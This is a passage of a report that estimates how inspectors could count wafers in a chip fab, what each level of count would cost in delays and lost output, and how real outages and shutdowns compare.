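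Many dummies are easy to recognise. Quartz dummies are transparent, unlike silicon. *Polysilicon Dummy Wafers and Process Used Therewith* (Boyle, 2008) describes dummies that are made of many small silicon crystals, are rough on both sides and are sometimes as thick as two millimetres. Inspectors would have to check the front of ordinary silicon dummies for a circuit pattern.

Inspectors can reach dummy wafers more easily in some furnaces than in others. The furnace in the 2022 patent application keeps dummies in FOUPs on internal racks, so its transfer mechanism can bring them to a load port. *Wafer boat having improved wafer holding capability* describes a design that avoids loading and unloading dummies for every run. If the dummies stay on the boat, inspectors may have to wait until it leaves the heat and ask the fab to remove them, or check them during maintenance.

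### Wafers stuck in a broken tool

A tool can also stop with product wafers inside and may wait days for a spare part. Helms and colleagues report that furnaces were typically available for use 94 to 98 percent of the time. At that rate, between one and four of the example fab's 70 furnaces would be out of service at a time, some of them empty for maintenance. One full furnace awaiting repair on the day of a count would be normal, but ten would be suspicious, and inspectors should check when the first alarms occurred.

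E90 has several final states for wafers that did not finish normally. "Aborted" and "stopped" mean that the tool ended the process early and the wafer needs special treatment. "Lost" means that the wafer has broken or that something other than the tool has removed it. An operator could hide a theft by marking the stolen wafer "lost", because the tool would no longer list the wafer and the tool's record would match its contents. Inspectors should match every "lost" entry to a scrap record and to a wafer or its pieces in the sealed bins.

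Engineers may also rescue wafers by hand after a failure and finish processing them. E90 has no suitable state for this, according to the 2026 SEMI proposal, which would add one for reworked wafers. Until that state is added, inspectors would have to compare the tool's alarms with the repair log and ask to see each rescued wafer.

If wafers are still inside a tool that is waiting for a spare part, inspectors could treat the tool like a sealed reactor core. They would record which wafers the fab says are inside and seal the load ports and service doors. When the part arrived, they would return to watch staff open the tool and remove the wafers.

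## What the count would cost the fab

Inspectors could do nearly all of the count while the fab keeps running, so the cost depends on how many wafers have to wait, for how long, and whether any tool runs out of work. The example fab produces about 55 wafers an hour. Chip manufacturers rarely publish their prices, so the calculations below assume $20,000 a wafer, in line with common press estimates for advanced processes. At that price, an hour without output costs the fab about $1.1 million in sales, and a day costs $27 million.

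### Waiting lots and bottleneck tools

A lot in the example fab spends about 68 of its 91 days in storage or on vehicles. If it goes to a sorter during that time and returns before its next tool is free, the inspection doesn't delay it. If it misses its turn, the tool processes another lot instead, so the inspected lot finishes a little later but the fab's total output stays the same.

Idle time is different at the bottleneck, the group of tools with the least spare capacity, because the fab can't finish wafers faster than these tools process them. The bottleneck is often in lithography. *Integrating Critical Queue Time Constraints into SMT2020 Simulation Models* (Kopp, Hassoun and colleagues, 2020) uses a model fab in which some lithography tools are busy about 97 percent of the time. In the older, real fab that Ben-Salem and colleagues studied, the figure for the lithography workshop was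 91 percent.

A tool that is normally busy 97 percent of the time has less than two spare minutes an hour. If it stands idle for an hour, it needs about 32 hours to catch up, if nothing else goes wrong. A tool that is busy 91 percent of the time needs about ten. A tool with no spare time never catches up, so the fab loses that hour's output.

In the example fab, each wafer visits lithography 81 times, and a scanner with its track handles 100 wafers an hour. Idling one scanner for an hour therefore loses the fab about 1.2 finished wafers (100/81), worth roughly $25,000. Inspectors can avoid this loss by taking a lot from a scanner's queue only when another lot is ready to replace it.

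### Four levels of disruption

The table gives rough estimates for the example fab. The openings are of product carriers only.

| Level | Time | Wafers delayed | Output lost | Risk of scrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records and carrier survey | 2.5 hours | 15,000, by up to 33 minutes | None, if bottleneck tools have lots waiting | Very low |
| Survey plus 668 openings | About 14 hours more | Another 16,700, by about half an hour | None, on the same condition | Low, if urgent lots go first |
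| Transport pause | 15 minutes | 14,000, by 15 minutes or somewhat more | Up to 14 wafers ($280,000), or more if traffic recovers slowly | Perhaps 30 lots close to a queue-time limit |
| Full stop with the power on | 14 hours, then up to three days to recover | All 120,000 | About 1,700 wafers ($33 million) | Hundreds of lots, unless staff prepare for it |

During the survey, stocker cranes that have readers can scan their shelves in 33 minutes, while inspectors need two and a half hours for the overhead buffers. The fab makes 37 moves a minute, so if half of these start in a stocker, about 600 lots would have to wait for a crane to finish scanning. The fab could scan its stockers in groups so that the bottleneck tools always have another source of lots. Without readers, the survey would take much longer and would probably leave some tools without work.

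**Openings.** With four sorters each taking five minutes per carrier, opening 142 carriers takes about 3 hours, 668 takes 14 hours, and all 4,800 takes 100 hours. Opening the 167 carriers sampled from the empty, test and dummy group would add 3.5 hours without delaying any product.

There seems to be no independent published figure for sorter speed, so the five minutes per carrier is an assumption. It works out to 12 seconds a wafer if the sorter reads all 25 marks, but the combined plan requires only one mark from most carriers. If docking and the slot map take a minute and each reading takes 12 seconds, checking the 668 carriers takes about four hours. With sorters half as fast, it would take about eight hours, still well below the 14 hours in the table.

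Trips to and from the sorters would add about 4 percent to the fab's transport traffic if the openings were spread over 14 hours, or 15 percent if they took only four hours. Extra trips matter if every lot makes them all the time. Adusumilli and Wright (2004), in *Comparative Factory Analysis of Standard FOUP Capacities*, simulated a 300-millimetre fab and found up to 20 percent less WIP when measuring equipment was built into other tools, so that lots did not have to travel to it. With monthly counts, though, an average lot would be drawn for inspection only 0.4 times during its three months in the fab. Losing four sorters that production also needs may be a greater burden, but an agreement could pay for extra ones.

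**Transport pause.** A scanner finishes a full lot in 15 minutes, so it stays busy if one unprocessed lot is on a load port when the pause begins. About 555 moves have to wait during the pause. If the vehicles can handle a fifth more than normal traffic, they need 75 minutes after the pause to clear the backlog, and some tools may run short of lots during that time.

The nearest real equivalent to a full stop is TSMC's response to the April 2024 earthquake, when the company halted work but its fabs kept their power. Fortune (2024) reported that 70 percent of the tools were working again within ten hours. According to TrendForce, a market research firm, all of them were back before the end of the third day. If the example fab's output returned at the same pace, it would lose about 16 hours of production during the recovery, on top of the 14 hours for the openings. Opening every product carrier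 during the stop would raise the total loss to about 6,400 wafers, or $129 million. Recovery from a planned stop should be faster because no earthquake would have shaken the tools.

### Lots that cannot wait

Queue-time limits make some delays much more expensive than others. INFICON's *Managing Time Constraints between Process Steps in Wafer Fabs* gives the common example of a bake that must follow a clean within a set time. Limits also apply between wet etching and furnace steps. Kopp and colleagues explain that these limits keep oxide and contamination from forming on the wafer's surface. May, Kiefer and Lanza (2024) also list crystal growth and dust as dangers, and write that wafers can wait only several hours between many steps.

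According to Kopp and colleagues, a lot that exceeds its limit is likely to be scrapped. *Sampling-based release control of multiple lots in time* points out that rework takes tool time from other lots and slows the line.

*Criticality Measures for Time Constraint Tunnels in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Anthouard, Borodin and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 30 percent of process steps in an STMicroelectronics fab were under a time limit in 2021 and 2022. The limits ranged from one hour to 840 hours (five weeks), but 70 percent were shorter than 24 hours and 40 percent were between 8 and 16 hours. They often overlapped. An average group had three limits spread over four steps, and the largest had 25 limits over 48 steps.

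The 30 percent is a share of steps, not lots. If the example fab had the same share, and lots passed through these steps at the average pace, about 1,440 of its 4,800 lots would be under a time limit at any moment. The real number is probably lower, because fabs prioritize these lots when their time is running out.

About 200 of the 668 sampled carriers would then hold lots under a limit. Most of them could still go to a sorter, since half an hour matters little to a lot with six hours left. But an operator must not be able to protect a carrier from inspection by calling it urgent. An agreement could prevent this with a few rules:

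- The frozen list includes each lot's limit and the time when it expires, so the fab commits to both before the draw.
- A limit can postpone an opening but never cancel it. Inspectors keep the carrier in view and follow it to its next tool, where the load port opens it and takes a slot map anyway. The lot goes to a sorter as soon as it has enough time to spare.
- The postponement has a maximum, such as 24 hours. At the example fab's average pace, a group of limits over 48 steps would otherwise keep a lot away from the sorter for more than four days.
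- Inspectors compare the number of postponed lots with the fab's usual figures. If 30 percent of lots are normally under a limit, a sample of 668 should rarely include more than about 225.

During a 15-minute transport pause, only lots with less than 15 minutes left before their time limits are in immediate danger. If the 1,440 lots had 12-hour limits and were spread evenly over those 12 hours, 30 would have that little time left. Vehicles could deliver these lots during the pause while inspectors watched.

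A full stop would put far more lots at risk. INFICON gives the example of a step that takes one hour per lot and that lots must start within 24 hours. It advises against letting more than 24 lots wait there. If 24 lots arrived together and the tool immediately stopped for 14 hours, it could start only ten of them in time, and the other 14 would miss the limit. If half of the 1,440 lots in the example fab missed their limits, the fab would have to rework or scrap 18,000 wafers, more than ten times the output lost in the stop itself.

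The fab could avoid most of this by preparing. Kopp and colleagues simulate a policy that holds lots before a time-limited stretch if too many are already inside it. Before a planned stop, staff could hold all new lots at these points and let the lots already inside finish, which would take about a day for most limits. The fab would need advance notice to do this, so the count could not be a surprise.

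### What real interruptions did

The power cut in Yokkaichi, Japan, on 15 June 2019 lasted 13 minutes, about as long as the transport pause. It affected five memory fabs, and some were still not back to normal almost two weeks later, according to TrendForce's *Toshiba Recovering Slower Than Expected from the Power Outage* (2019). Western Digital, which ran the fabs in a joint venture with Toshiba Memory, stated its expected loss in storage capacity rather than wafers. TechSpot reported that the loss was about six exabytes and that full production would not return until mid-July. AnandTech's *Western Digital: Nearly All NAND Capacities Resumed Normal Operations* put the cost to Western Digital alone at $315 million to $339 million.

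Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, lost power and water during the winter storm of February 2021 and was shut for about four weeks. A Samsung executive said the shutdown affected about 71,000 wafers and caused 300 billion to 400 billion won in damage (ChannelNews, *Texas Power and Water Outages Cost Samsung Over $347 Million*), which is roughly $4,000 to $5,000 a wafer. The plant used older 14 to 65 nanometre processes, so the same number of AI wafers would have been worth far more. The fab was back at 90 percent of capacity by the end of March, according to SamMobile (2021).

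TSMC recovered much faster from the earthquake of 21 January 2025. Normal production resumed within a few days, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake* (2025). TSMC (2025) reported no structural damage and normal power and water, but it had to scrap some wafers and estimated its losses at NT$5.3 billion (about $160 million) after insurance. It did not say how many wafers it scrapped, but Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers* cited a press estimate of up to 20,000.

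In October 2026, a gas cylinder exploded during unloading at Intel's Fab 28 in Israel, killing two workers. Globes' *Kiryat Gat explosion proves costly for Intel* (2026) reported that the fab had been closed for two weeks and that Intel was still assessing which wafers in the line it could use. Tom's Hardware's *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown, to cost $600 million* reported that Intel expected to lose about $600 million in revenue over two quarters. At the assumed wafer price, two weeks without output would cost the example fab about $370 million, which is the same order of magnitude as Intel's expected loss.

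These events are poor guides to the harm from a planned 15-minute pause in vehicle transport, even though the power cut at Yokkaichi lasted a similar 13 minutes. A power cut interrupts every tool in the middle of its work, and the fab may also lose the clean air and steady temperature that protect its wafers. An abrupt stop can upset the temperature and pressure inside tools and ruin wafers worth hundreds of billions of won, according to a Korean press report cited in TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Begins Preemptive Strike Measures on May 14, Shifts Product Mix* (2026). In a transport pause, the power stays on and every tool finishes what it has started.

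A stop can do harm even with advance notice. The utilities warned Samsung before they cut off the Austin plant, and the executive said the company had time to prepare, but the shutdown still affected 71,000 wafers.

### Using shutdowns that the fab has already planned

NXP, a chip manufacturer with two fabs in Austin, idles its plants for scheduled maintenance. Idling a plant safely normally takes about a week, and restarting it takes another two. If the example fab's output fell steadily to zero over one week and rose steadily over the next two, the fab would lose about 14,000 wafers, worth $280 million. No inspectorate could reasonably demand a shutdown just for a count, but counting during one that is already scheduled would add very little to its cost.

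Samsung's preparations for a strike planned for 21 May 2026 show what winding down a much larger operation involves. An industry official quoted in The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics considers scaling down chip production to brace for strike impact* (2026) said that chip manufacturers need to start adjusting production at least a week ahead. Samsung reportedly slowed some lines gradually, a procedure called a warm-down, and cut the number of new wafers on some of them by about 30 percent, according to The Financial News (2026).

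An idle fab still needs many workers. The Financial News' *Some Production Lines Begin 'Warm-Down' Ahead of Strike* (2026) reported that Samsung would need 7,087 workers a day during the strike to keep its plants safe and stop its products from deteriorating.

During a planned shutdown, inspectors get the same access as on a maintenance visit, but to most of the tools at once, and carriers stay in place for days. The operator again knows the dates in advance, so these visits could only supplement the random counts.

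A shutdown may also move carriers to where the records are weakest. According to The Asia Business Daily's *"We Can't Just Let Them Be Damaged Inside"*, Samsung was taking about 15,000 FOUPs, holding some 360,000 wafers, out of the automated transport and storage equipment at one site to keep them from being trapped there. That many wafers is three times the example fab's entire WIP. Inspectors would need to watch such carriers leave storage and apply seals to them, because the transport software would no longer track their location.

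Inspectors could also count wafers after an accident, when the fab may already be checking them. NXP inspected all the wafers in its cleanrooms after the Texas storm, and Intel was doing something similar after the explosion. Joining such a check would add little cost, and inspectors would have a strong reason to do it, because false scrap entries are easiest to hide among thousands of ruined wafers.

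### Compared with a nuclear plant

Plants that make uranium fuel usually stop for a few days for stocktaking. In a three-day stop, the example fab would lose 0.8 percent of a year's production, or 4,000 wafers worth $80 million, before any losses from restarting. Twelve counts a year without a stop would be much cheaper. Even if each count caused mistakes that lost an hour of output, the annual loss would be about 670 wafers, or 0.14 percent of production.

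Stopping a fuel plant also lets staff recover the uranium that has collected in the process lines, whereas a fab's owner would gain little from a stop. Light water reactors are a better precedent, because they have to shut down for refuelling anyway and inspectors can do much of their work then. The closest model is probably the French enrichment plant Georges Besse II, where better instruments let the operator keep its cylinders connected during the inventory.

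### Inspectors, training and security

No one has published staffing figures for a fab count, so the next table gives an estimate for the example fab. It assumes that the cranes have readers and that cameras do some of the watching.

| Task | People and time | Inspector-days |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier survey | 20 people, one shift | 20 |
| Openings at four sorters | 8 people, two shifts | 16 |
| Watching tools that hold sampled wafers | 8 people, three shifts | 24 |
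| Testing records and tracing lots | 5 people, four days | 20 |
| Total | | 80 |

For comparison, the IAEA allowed about 30 inspector-days for a typical fuel plant in 1985. If an inspector costs $1,500 a day, including travel and overheads, the 80 days come to $120,000. The fab would also have to provide an escort for each of the 60 inspector-days on the floor, at perhaps another $90,000. The total of $210,000 is less than the fab would lose in sales if it stopped completely for 12 minutes. At these prices, adding inspectors is better than adding disruption. Ten extra people for a day would cost $15,000, and if they kept one scanner from sitting idle for an hour, they would save $25,000.

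Monthly counts would need 960 inspector-days a year for each fab. A team of 20 people, each working 200 days a year, could cover about four fabs, but simultaneous counts at several plants would require more people for a short time.

Before entering the cleanroom, every inspector would need training in how to put on the protective clothing, move without stirring up particles, and respond to an alarm. Tsai (2026), in *Second fire in less than two weeks disrupts SK Hynix's Cheongju chip campus*, reports that fabs depend on hazardous gases and chemicals, and that the latest fire at the South Korean memory plant led to the evacuation of thousands of workers. Training each of the 20 inspectors for three days a year would cost $90,000 in total, which four fabs could share.

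Security is harder to price. The fab would have to vet the inspectors, check their equipment, cover some screens and plan routes that avoid its most sensitive tools. Much of this would be familiar, because engineers from the tool manufacturers regularly enter fabs to install and repair equipment, and some also visit the fab's competitors. Inspectors from a foreign government would face more suspicion than these engineers do. If the extra precautions cost $1 million a year, the whole programme of monthly counts would cost about $3.5 million a year, or 0.04 percent of the example fab's annual sales of $9.6 billion. A leaked manufacturing process could cost the owner far more, so the owner would probably bargain harder over what inspectors may see than over their wages.
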